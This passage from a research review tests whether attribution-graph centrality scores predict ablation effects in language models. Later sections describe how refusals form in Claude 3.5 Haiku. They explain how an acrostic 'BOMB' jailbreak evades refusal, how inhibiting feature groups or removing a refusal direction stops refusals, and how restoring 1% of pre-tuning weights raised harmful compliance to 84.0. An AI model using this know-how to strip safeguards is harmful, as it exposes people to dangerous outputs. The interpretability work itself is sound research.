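Real backups behave somewhat like B. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name in the IOI task. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight backup heads, identified in earlier research, roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group alone.

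Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of each component in the intact model sometimes cannot distinguish a perfectly silent backup from an irrelevant component. They instead ablate each candidate twice, first with the main components in place and then without them, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. B's effect would grow from 0 to 6. On the IOI task, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

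### Does a backup have to switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues think most apparent self-repair comes from components that oppose a signal all the time, which they call counterweights. When an experimenter removes the signal, the opposition goes too. They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. As the researchers changed those neurons' activations, the contributions of 68 of the 81 later components they tested changed in a roughly straight line, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. If a component had switched on suddenly, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped.

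An active counterweight appears in the graph, so a centrality score can account for it. Suppose a feature C takes half of R's activation and subtracts it from the logit. Removing R then lowers the logit by 3.5 instead of 7. The signed path sum matches this, giving R a score of 7 × (1 − 0.5) = 3.5. The influence score is too high because it adds the path through C instead of subtracting it. Neither score accounts for a silent backup such as B, which is inactive and therefore missing from the graph.

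Both mechanisms probably exist. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task with a one-word answer, and chose components whose outputs had a readable meaning. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one by one from a small model. The backup response gradually grew, and the heads that normally suppress copying gradually suppressed it less. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups didn't reproduce the response, so some of the signal must have travelled by other routes.

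Normalisation can also produce self-repair. If ablating a component shrinks the residual stream by 10%, dividing by the smaller size makes what remains about 11% larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this rescaling contributes to self-repair, along with small sets of neurons that stop erasing a signal once it is gone. The attribution graph holds normalisation fixed, so it leaves the rescaling out. The size of the rescaling's contribution seems to vary a good deal. The backups that Gong and colleagues studied kept about 80% of their growth when the researchers held normalisation fixed.

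Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but it varied widely between prompts. It usually restored only part of the effect and sometimes more than the ablation had removed, so we can't rely on one correction for every ablation.

A small effect from removing a central node is also not enough to establish self-repair. If self-repair is the explanation, removing the node and its supposed backups together should have a large effect, and removing similar components shouldn't reveal the same backups. Gong and colleagues tested the second prediction. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and change to the model's output. Removing those sets didn't reveal the backups, and the method's ranking was slightly worse than chance.

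### When fifteen features are not enough

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows how hard group ablations can be to interpret. Munigety used a sparse autoencoder to find features in GPT-2 small's activations during the IOI task. Many of the features each responded to one particular name when it was the right answer. Ablating one of them lowered that name's lead by about 0.67 logits on average and had almost no effect on prompts about other names. Yet when Munigety ablated fifteen such features at once, the model still got 98% of the prompts right.

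Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways, which is plausible given its known backup heads. But the ten most selective features each responded to a different name, so the group ablation may have removed only one or two features that mattered on any one prompt. The share of correct answers was also a coarse measure, because it can miss a drop in the right name's lead, which fell on average from 3.71 to 3.33 logits after the ablation. A fairer group test would remove several features active on the same prompt and report the change in logits as well as the answer.

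### What does a centrality score have to beat?

A positive correlation between centrality and ablation effects isn't enough to make centrality useful, because cheaper scores may do just as well.

Activation size takes the least compute to measure, since one run of the model gives it for every feature. But a large activation doesn't guarantee an effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a component in a small model that is strongly active on most forms of "is", but mostly matters when a word such as "it" or "there" came earlier. Selectivity can also mislead. Among Munigety's ten most selective features, the one for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he wasn't, but ablating it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. Ablating the feature for "Jane", which had a ratio of 19, caused a drop of 1.16. The correlation between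 selectivity and effect was −0.56, but ten features are too few to show that the relationship is generally negative.

Gradients cost one extra backward pass. The usual score multiplies the change we plan to make to an activation by the slope of the behaviour at its current value:

$$g_v = (a_v - a'_v)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

The gradient estimate equals the signed path sum when attention and normalisation are frozen and the replacement value is zero. Without the freezing, the gradient also includes small effects on where attention heads attend, which the standard graph omits. An ordinary gradient could therefore predict the effects of some ablations better than any score from the graph, with a fraction of the computation.

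Like the graph, a gradient misses a backup that is inactive. It gives R a score of 7, although removing R lowers the logit by only 1. Integrated gradients use the average slope as R moves from its original value to the replacement value. As R falls from 7 to 3, the logit falls at the same rate. Below 3, B offsets every further loss, so the slope is zero. The average slope is 4/7, which gives R a score of 4. This is closer to the true effect of 1, but it still leaves out the jump in the logit when B switches on.

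*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradient scores with ablations in transformers trained on two simple tasks. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing a sequence but 0.27 for sorting one, and in some training runs it was negative. Gradients overrated components in early layers and underrated those in late ones. However, ablating the overrated components together did 14 times as much damage as their individual effects predicted. Some of them may have mattered more than single ablations suggested, so the gradient scores may have been less wrong than the correlation implies.

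Scores learned from interventions take more compute and usually do better. *Matryoshka attribution* adjusts a score for every component over thousands of training steps. At each step, it picks a number $k$ at random, mostly keeps the $k$ highest-scoring components, and mostly replaces the others with their values on another prompt. Scores rise for components that help preserve the original behaviour. On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. Centrality doesn't have to match this to be worth using, because it needs no training once the graph exists, so learned scores are better treated as an estimate of what is achievable.

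Bushnaq and colleagues train a network to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a model needs each small piece of its weights on a given input. They call these predictions "causal importance" values, but here the term means a measured change in behaviour after a particular intervention. A piece gets a low value only if removing it, fully or partly, does no harm in any combination with the other dispensable pieces. Suppose two pieces have equal and opposite effects on an output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so both should get a high value. This is a stricter standard than a single ablation, and the reliability of the values depends on how well the network was trained.

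### A fair test

A fair test starts by fixing the choices that could otherwise be tuned to give a good result: the centrality measure, edge direction, pruning threshold and type of ablation. Researchers can try out options on one set of prompts, but should report results on another. The second set should include rewordings, because a feature can still recognise the same thing in a reworded prompt while affecting the model's output less. When Munigety rephrased the IOI sentences, the name features' activations fell by only 10 to 20%, but the effect of ablating them fell by about half.

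The main result could be the rank correlation between centrality and the size of the ablation effect, calculated for each prompt and then averaged across prompts. Averaging this way matters because features on the same prompt affect one another, so 500 features from one graph are not 500 independent observations. The sign of each effect needs a separate check, because a feature that causes a refusal and one that prevents it could have equally large effects.

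A rank correlation covers the whole list, but most people will only look at the top, so a second measure is the overlap between the $k$ most central features and the $k$ with the largest effects. With $n$ features, the average overlap by chance is $k^2/n$, which is one feature for the top 20 of 400. In the original worked graph, the top two features are R and P by influence, and R and H by ablation. They share one feature, which is the average overlap by chance for $k = 2$ and $n = 4$.

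The next comparison is with random features from the same layers and token positions and with similar activations. Without this matching, a centrality score might succeed only because it ranks features in late layers highly, and these tend to have large direct effects on the output. One random set isn't enough, because results can vary widely between sets. When Gong and colleagues froze random sets of eight heads after removing the main ones, the average drop was 0.27 logits, with a spread of 0.37. A more direct check is to predict ablation effects from layer, activation and gradient, and see whether adding centrality improves the predictions on new prompts.

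Removing features in groups guards against self-repair. Researchers can ablate the top 1, 5, 10 and 20 features together and compare the results with those for matched random groups of the same size. They can't predict a group's effect from the effects of its individual features, and removing a larger group won't necessarily cause a large drop. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small did less damage to the IOI task than replacing those of the 26 heads thought to carry it out. Building a second attribution graph with the top features removed could also help, because a backup such as B would then be active and get its own node.

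Running some ablations twice, first with attention patterns frozen and then with them free to change, is also useful. The frozen run tests whether the score predicts what the graph describes, while the free run tests whether it predicts what the model does. If a score predicts the frozen results well but the free results badly, the problem lies in what the graph leaves out.

Finally, changing a feature might stop refusals by damaging the model, so researchers should also check harmless requests, unrelated text and general abilities. *Matryoshka attribution* gives an example that uses weights instead of features. Its method chose 1% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to restore to their values from before instruction tuning. This raised a measure of compliance with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0 and lowered a score for following instructions from 74.7 to only 71.7. When a gradient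 method chose the 1%, compliance rose to 59.5 but the instruction score fell to 47.5, a drop that a test of refusals alone would have missed.

### Pruning has already chosen the nodes

Testing centrality on a graph already pruned by influence can show whether the score ranks the remaining nodes correctly, but not whether pruning removed nodes that mattered, such as H in the worked graph.

This selection can bias the results in either direction. The remaining features all have fairly high influence scores, and a narrow range of scores usually weakens a correlation. But if researchers compare these features with random features from the whole model, most of which do nothing on the prompt, even a poor ranking will look good.

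The solution is to calculate centrality before pruning where possible, and to ablate some of the discarded features too. Suppose 1,000 features are active and pruning keeps 100. We could ablate those 100 and a random 100 of the 900 discarded features, then count each of the sampled discarded features nine times when estimating the correlation for the whole graph. This takes 200 ablations, which is twice as many as testing only the kept features but a fifth as many as testing all 1,000.

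Bushnaq and colleagues show that a small graph can be misleading. They pruned a graph of how their model predicts a closing bracket to the fewest pieces they could find that still made the prediction, which left 14. But the prediction failed completely when they partly restored the discarded pieces in the most damaging combination they could find. When they required the graph for a closely related prediction to withstand such combinations, it kept 162 pieces. Graphs pruned without that requirement often gave the right token a higher probability than the full model did, which suggests that pruning had removed parts of the computation that lowered that probability. Pruning by influence involves no interventions, so it offers even less assurance that the discarded nodes didn't matter.

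## How well do graph scores predict ablation effects in language models?

The influence score is the graph score that has been tested most directly against ablation in language models, and it predicted ablation effects better than two simpler scores. The evidence for PageRank is weaker, and there seems to be no published test of betweenness. Several of the clearest results come from studies that use a graph to find groups of nodes instead of ranking individual nodes.

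### The influence score

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in the ordinary run and $q_i$ is its probability after the ablation. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" a probability of 0.2, and an ablation changes these to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.33.

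The influence score predicted these changes best, followed by the weight of a feature's direct edge to the output, and then the feature's activation. Direct edges ignore every path with more than one step, so following the longer paths seems to improve the predictions. The test covered all the features, so pruning hadn't already removed those with low scores.

It is less clear how useful the influence score's advantage is. The correlations are computed on logarithms, so distinguishing an effect of 0.0001 from one of 0.001 counts as much as distinguishing 0.1 from 1. If most features have tiny effects, a score could correlate well by ranking features that nobody would want to ablate. The overlap between the 20 highest-scoring features and the 20 with the largest effects would be more informative.

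The baselines also left out the most obvious competitor, a feature's activation times its gradient, which researchers can compute without building the graph.

KL divergence also doesn't measure the direction of an effect. The 18-layer model that the paper mostly studies was trained only to predict ordinary text, not to refuse requests.

The type of ablation also matters. A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, and part of what it adds at layer 3 may represent the real model's response to a change at layer 2. Subtracting its contribution at every layer as the model runs could therefore count that response twice. Ameisen and colleagues instead calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance, hold the MLPs to those values up to a chosen layer, and let only the later layers respond. The fixed MLPs can't compensate for the missing feature, so the test could miss some self-repair.

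They also tested the score between pairs of features by ablating one feature and recording the relative change in a later feature's activation. Across 20 prompts, the size of this change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ablated feature's influence on the later one. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a large effect but little influence.

Some of this agreement is built in, because an edge describes the linear effect of one feature on another, and an ablation with frozen attention patterns measures almost the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the informative test is whether the graph also predicts effects that pass through other features. The figure of 0.72 doesn't separate those indirect effects from the direct ones.

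### How far does the agreement last?

The influence score describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. It can predict the effects of ablations well only if that model responds to changes as the original does. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared how their internal activations shifted.

One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. These figures are consistent with each other. If two shifts both have a length of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is

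$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

The replacement model's response could therefore have been about the right size while pointing roughly 37 degrees away from the real one.

Over later layers, the direction drifted gradually, but the errors in size became very large, especially for the largest transcoders. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause, because they stop the replacement model from rescaling its residual stream. They also froze attention patterns in both models for this comparison, so the gap would probably be wider if attention could change.

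Graph scores can misjudge the size of effects and still rank features correctly if the errors affect every feature alike. But a change to an early feature passes through more layers, so the score is probably less reliable for early features than for late ones. That would make it harder to find the features that recognise a harmful request, if they come well before the features that promote the first word of a refusal.

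Cross-layer transcoders may help by shortening the paths from input to output. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, these paths averaged 2.3 edges, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. Errors also built up slightly faster over several layers with the largest ordinary transcoders.

Setting a feature to zero often didn't change the model's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to push features to negative multiples of their original activations. In one prompt, the model had to abbreviate "National Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG". Inhibiting the features for putting an A in second place barely affected the output at the standard strength but had a visible effect at five times that strength. The weak result is partly explained by the size of this group, which contained only one feature, compared with six for the letter D. A single ablation can therefore understate the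 importance of the step a feature belongs to.

### PageRank on merged graphs

Dai and colleagues come closest to testing PageRank by ablation. They muted a node in their merged graphs by setting the activations at its layer to zero wherever its token appeared in the model's reasoning. Another language model then judged whether the output still meant the same thing. The table shows how often it judged that the meaning had changed.

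| Model | Ranks 1–10, average | Ranks 11–20, average | Ranks 1–10, highest | Ranks 11–20, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The gap between the two groups was small in the largest model, and a single node seems to account for nearly all of it. If we leave out the most damaging node from each group of ten in Llama, the other nine average about 0.22 in both groups.

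Depth could explain much of the remaining difference. In the Llama ranking, nine of the top ten nodes are in the last layer and the other is in the layer before it. Ranks 11 to 20 are split evenly between those two layers. In Qwen3-0.6B, whose layers run from 0 to 27, the average layer is 25.8 for the top ten and 24.1 for the next ten. Dai and colleagues muted the full stop at each layer of this model in turn, and muting it in the upper layers changed the output more often. PageRank may have done well simply because it ranks nodes near the output highly.

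Token frequency is another possible explanation. In every model, the most damaging node was a space token in the last layer. Muting it interferes with the model at every space in its reasoning, whereas muting a rare word interferes at only a few positions. A good control would be random nodes from the same layers with similarly common tokens, but the comparison includes no random nodes. It also contains at least one labelling error, since it lists a node at layer 31 of a 28-layer model.

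The measure counts a change in output whether it makes the answer better or worse. In one problem, there are 7 crayons in a drawer and 6 on a desk, and someone adds 4 more crayons and 8 pairs of scissors. The model originally answered 19 crayons, but after the researchers muted the full stop at layer 25, it gave the right answer, 17. When they muted "the" at layer 27 on another problem, the model got stuck repeating the phrase "Sharper Information".

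Their result for in-degree concerns layers more than individual nodes. They compared each layer's share of the graph's incoming edges with how often muting the full stop at that layer made Qwen3-0.6B switch out of English. The peaks of the two measures lined up in the middle layers. This is suggestive, but it covers one token in one small model, and they didn't report a correlation. In-degree also stays high in later layers, where muting tends to alter the reasoning instead of the language. On arithmetic problems, the full stop had 14 incoming edges at layer 15, 134 at layer 20 and 147 at layer 25.

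The evidence is better for the tracing method that produced the graphs. Dai and colleagues kept only the tokens that their graphs traced as contributing to an answer, deleted the rest, and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. It did so more often than when they kept random tokens or the tokens that received the most attention. Those are proper baselines, but the test didn't use PageRank.

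Nobody seems to have published even this much evidence for betweenness. Zhao and colleagues used it only to help detect reasoning errors. An ablation test would be straightforward with existing software, but there is little reason to expect betweenness to predict ablation effects well, because it leaves out most of the paths in a forward pass.

### PageRank as a guide to pruning

An older line of work uses PageRank to decide which neurons to delete so that a model runs faster. In 2024, Hoffmann and colleagues tested their weighted version of PageRank on four small image classifiers, removing between 10% and 50% of the neurons in each layer. The pruned networks kept 67% of their original accuracy on average across those amounts, compared with 66% when removing the neurons with the smallest activations, 65% when removing those with the smallest weights, and 58% when removing neurons at random.

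Activation size is the most important baseline because the PageRank formula already uses it. Adding the graph improved on activation alone by only about one percentage point. On one of the four classifiers, activation alone did at least as well as PageRank at every pruning level.

They then pruned a language model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. The SliceGPT method prunes by deleting rows and columns of the weight matrices.

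| Share of model removed | PageRank | SliceGPT | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 5% | 49.5% | 43.5% | 32.7% |
| 10% | 43.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% |
| 20% | 33.7% | 32.1% | 31.7% |
| 30% | 31.2% | 32.3% | 31.9% |
| 40% | 32.4% | 31.6% | 31.8% |

Four of the tests offer about four options per question and two offer two, so random guessing would average about 33%. PageRank was clearly ahead when Hoffmann and colleagues removed 5% or 10% of the model. By 20%, all three methods had reduced the model to roughly the level of guessing, so differences beyond that point mean very little. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't include activation size as a baseline for the language model, though it had nearly matched PageRank on the image classifiers.

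Even a very good pruning score wouldn't show whether central nodes drive a behaviour. Pruning tests remove the lowest-scoring neurons and measure whether general ability survives. A score could reliably identify useless neurons and still rank the useful ones wrongly. This graph was also quite different from an attribution graph, because it connected the MLPs by their weights and left out attention.

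### From single nodes to groups

Single ablations can miss nodes that have backups, but a graph can help by showing which nodes belong together. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, did this for attention heads, using only the model's weights. The strength of the connection between two heads is

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where $W$ is the matrix that determines what the earlier head adds to the residual stream, $R$ is the matrix that determines what the later head takes from it, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $C$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the directions that one head adds to are the ones that the other responds to.

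Of the 28,512 possible connections between attention heads in GPT-2 small, Wang kept the 1,051 that were strongest relative to others of the same kind. A community detection algorithm, which finds groups of nodes with unusually many connections among themselves, then divided the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model copy whatever came next.

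To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict the copy only from the original tokens, so the drop in its loss between the original and the copy measures how well it copies. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads in the community with their averages reduced this drop by 94.7%. Doing the same to random sets of heads, matched for size and layer, typically reduced it by 1.9%. Ablating only the five induction heads reduced it by 60.8%, so the other heads had a large effect as a group, even though ablating any one of them alone had almost none.

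The ablation gave similar results in six models, up to Pythia-2.8B. In the larger models, the community can include more than half the heads in a layer, so a control set with the same number of heads in that layer must include some of the community's heads. Wang therefore also reports controls matched only for size. The result supports using graphs to find groups of heads, but it doesn't show that every community has a distinct function, because Wang ablated only the one whose function was already known.

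Wang then used the same connections to rank directions in the residual stream by how strongly all the heads and the model's input and output matrices connect to them. From the ten highest-ranked directions, Wang picked the two most closely tied to a token's position. Deleting those two eliminated 82% to 96% of copying in six models, while deleting two random directions usually had almost no effect.

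However, two directions chosen from the model's activations alone destroyed slightly more copying in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. Deleting the chosen directions also did a lot of general damage. In Pythia-6.9B, it raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens fell by a factor of more than 5,000. Because the damage was so severe, the ablation can't show that the directions are specific to copying.

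Heads can also be grouped by their activity. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) borrowed methods from brain research and linked heads that tended to be strongly active on the same tokens. In GPT-2 small, the resulting communities partly matched the known roles of the 26 heads involved in the indirect object task. Agreement was 0.37 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, compared with about 0.17 when they shuffled the roles. They ran no ablations and offer the communities as hypotheses for later causal tests.

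They also found that strong connections in the weights do little to predict which heads are active together. The overall correlation between connection strength and joint activity was −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B, although it reached 0.40 in Pythia's early layers. A centrality score based on weights could therefore pick out different heads from one based on activity, even before either is compared with ablation results.

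### Groups of neurons that stand in for one another

Shilov, Fel and colleagues looked for groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026). For each of ten million prompts, they picked the five neurons per layer with the highest attribution scores, then linked neurons that were picked together unusually often.

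Shilov and colleagues corrected for how often each neuron scores highly, because neurons that score highly on many prompts will often appear together by chance. Suppose two neurons are each among the top scorers on 100 of 1,000 prompts. We would expect them to coincide on 10 prompts by chance. If they coincide on 40, the excess is roughly ten standard deviations, which is enough to justify an edge between them. Without this correction, the strongest hubs in the graph could just be the neurons that score highly on the most prompts. They also excluded 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top scorers on more than a fifth of prompts.

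One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On random prompts ending in "an", ablating all six produced a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually did almost nothing. The six were also nearly sufficient within their layers. Keeping only these neurons and four always-on ones, out of the 86,016 in those layers, produced a median divergence of 0.05.

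They then removed the members of the community in different combinations, with the other neurons in those layers already gone apart from the always-on ones:

| Members removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The most damaging two | 0.65 |
| The most damaging three | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

One neuron in layer 14 could restore most of the behaviour by itself, yet removing it from the full group changed almost nothing. Researchers who ablated nodes one at a time would conclude that none of the six mattered, and a centrality score that ranked them highly would look wrong. Some groups lack this redundancy. In a community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

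Across new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a community that was both necessary and sufficient in at least one layer 10.3% of the time, compared with about 3% for communities with shuffled members. The prompts came mainly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and most of the behaviours involved common phrases, grammar, formatting or suppressing particular words. They didn't test refusal.

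In a smaller experiment, they compared ways of choosing the top neurons:

| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output vector | 2.7% |
| Activation alone | 2.7% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.9% |

Activation times gradient is close to the absolute value of a signed path sum, although attention and normalisation weren't frozen here. Its success therefore gives some support to scores that follow paths to the output. Activation alone did no better than shuffling, which suggests it is an easier baseline to beat here than in the pruning study. But the experiment measured how useful each score was for building communities, not how well it ranks single neurons.

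### Do important nodes belong to one task?

A node can be very important for one behaviour because it is important for all of them. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each example, they estimated how much every attention head and MLP block contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components in the top 10% on at least half of its examples.

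They then ablated each task's circuit and measured the fall in accuracy on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, and there are $n$ tasks, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating other tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 20, the gap between the two drops is 40 points. Scoring components by integrated gradients produced a measured gap of only 0.7 points, while relevance patching, another gradient-based method, produced a gap of 5.4 points.

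So these components mattered, but hardly more for their own task than for the others. The circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily, largely because they shared MLP blocks. With integrated gradients, the average overlap between two tasks' circuits was 0.56, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their components.

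A component can also score highly on many examples without being necessary. The circuits for Boolean logic were fairly consistent across examples, but ablating them did only slightly more damage than ablating random components of the same types.

The two scoring methods often ranked components' importance differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36 on the same example. This limits how accurate they can both be, because two rankings that each have a correlation of $r$ with the true effects must have a correlation of at least $2r^2-1$ with each other. At 0.36, they can't both have a correlation above about 0.82 with the true effects, and both could be far lower. Which components are included in a circuit therefore depends heavily on the scoring method, even before anyone calculates centrality.

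Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task than circuits of heads and MLP blocks, but less consistent across examples. Ablating a task's own neurons damaged that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did. But with integrated gradients, the neurons that recurred on at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks. A ranking of neurons from one prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of which neurons matter on another prompt for the same task. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that circuits made of sparse features aren't both consistent and specific either.

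This seems to conflict with the reusable communities that Shilov and colleagues found, but the two studies define a behaviour differently. "Addition" is a human category, and a model may use different neurons for different kinds of sum. Choosing a vowel after "an" is much narrower, and the same six neurons handle it on thousands of prompts. "Refusal" could likewise cover several narrower behaviours, each with its own important nodes. If so, averaging centrality over all refusals would favour the nodes they share, which may include nodes that the model also uses when it complies.

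## Do central nodes drive refusals?

Influence scores seem to pick out features that matter for refusals, but the evidence is thin. Nobody seems to have tested degree, betweenness or PageRank on refusals. In the refusals that researchers have traced, paths converge on a few groups of features. But the feature that decides the outcome is sometimes inactive, and so missing from the graph, or acts through attention.

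### How a refusal forms

In the most detailed example, a prompt asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Mixing the two produces a toxic gas, so the model refuses, although it will advertise either one separately. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from "I", the first token of the refusal, and grouped the features by hand.

Features for the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activate features for the dangers of mixing them. These danger features and features for the human-assistant chat format activate a chain of three feature groups, which represent harmful requests, "the assistant should refuse", and saying "I" in a refusal. The boundaries between the three groups are fuzzy. The graph also contains features for warning the user, which the chat-format and refusal features suppress.

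To check this account, Lindsey and colleagues pushed three of the groups to negative multiples of their original activations, one group at a time:

| Group inhibited | Effect on other features | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the chemicals | Weakened the refusal chain and the warnings | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Suppressed the immediate refusal | Something closer to a public safety announcement |
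| Chat format | Suppressed the refusal and released the warnings | An immediate warning not to mix them |

All three interventions stopped the usual refusal, so all three groups are causally important if we measure the probability of "I". If we measure whether the model does what the user asked, only the first group clearly matters. In the other two cases, the features for the danger were still active, and the model warned the user instead of refusing. This is a bit like self-repair, except that a different safe behaviour replaces the refusal.

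The most central group may therefore not be the one whose removal matters most. If every path from the danger features to "I" runs through the harmful-request group, that group's influence score must be at least as high as the danger features' score, because every backward walk that reaches the danger features has already passed through it. Yet inhibiting the danger features had a larger effect on what the model would write. The comparison is rough because the interventions may have differed in strength relative to each group's normal range.

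Other refusals seem to have a similar structure. Lindsey and colleagues started from a general harmful-request feature and followed the transcoder's average weights backwards. They found features for particular harms, such as blackmail and assassination, which also respond to ordinary text outside chats. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. This suggests that a model learns features for many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects these features to more general ones that trigger a refusal.

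Lindsey and colleagues' influence ranking across 200 harmful prompts fits this account. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these features also had strong average weights between them. The agreement between influence scores and average weights isn't an independent test of the scores, because both come from the same transcoder. A proper test would ablate the features in order of rank, which they don't report doing.

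### When the graph misses the cause

A feature can contribute strongly to a refusal without explaining why the model refused. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Lindsey examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a prompt that spelled out "bomb" letter by letter and asked how to make one. In the graph, one "bomb" feature promoted several harmful-request features, so it would probably have a high influence score. But the feature was more active on a request for how to detect a bomb, a question the model answered. When Chen and Lindsey set the feature aside and traced further back, they mostly found error nodes.

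Although the graph couldn't show what drove the refusal, it did make one useful prediction. It gave little weight to the word "make", which implied that changing that word shouldn't affect the refusal. Chen and Lindsey confirmed this by replacing "make" with "detect". The model still refused, wrongly describing the harmless request as one about creating explosives.

Some refusals happen because a feature is inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found that "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active by default in chats, and that features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declines to answer because the unfamiliar name doesn't activate the suppressing features. With Michael Jordan, those features are active and the model answers "Basketball".

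On the Batkin prompt, the "known answer" features are inactive, so they have no centrality score. When the researchers activated them, the model stopped declining to answer and named a sport, seemingly at random. These features could change the outcome more than many features that a centrality measure would rank.

The reverse experiment failed. In the Batkin graph, "unknown name" features promote the "can't answer" features, so activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question should have made the model decline to answer. It didn't, even when the researchers increased the activation until the model's output broke down. Most of their other interventions worked, but only at high strengths, which they take as a sign that the graphs capture only part of the mechanism.

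An inactive feature also helps to explain the jailbreak that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. After the model had written "BOMB", its features for bombs were active, but most of its harmful-request features were not. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model hadn't yet connected "bomb" with the request to make one. When they activated the inactive "make a bomb" feature at that point, to ten times the level it reached later in the response, the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general "bomb" features, like those already active on the word, had much less effect. It never made a refusal the most likely outcome, and raised its probability to 6% at most.

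Standard attribution graphs can also miss causes that act through attention. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku always answered correctly. When they added a harmful intent to each question, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that harm-detection features at the attended positions interact with refusal features at the attending position, which reduces attention. No score computed on the standard graph could attribute that effect to these features.

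### One direction, many features

Earlier research suggested that refusal was much simpler. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in many open models depends on a single direction in the residual stream, according to the forum post *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. Removing that direction stopped the models from refusing, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless requests. *Refusal mechanisms*, a post about early experiments on Llama 2, had reported that patching a small set of attention heads was also enough to make the model refuse harmless requests.

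A single direction might sound like a single central node, but many features can contribute to the same direction. If $r$ is the refusal direction, with a length of 1, the strength of the refusal signal in the residual stream $x$ is

$$x \cdot r = \sum_v a_v\,(d_v \cdot r) + \text{contributions from other parts of the model}$$

where $a_v$ is a feature's activation and $d_v$ is its decoder vector. A feature adds to the signal if its decoder vector points partly along $r$.

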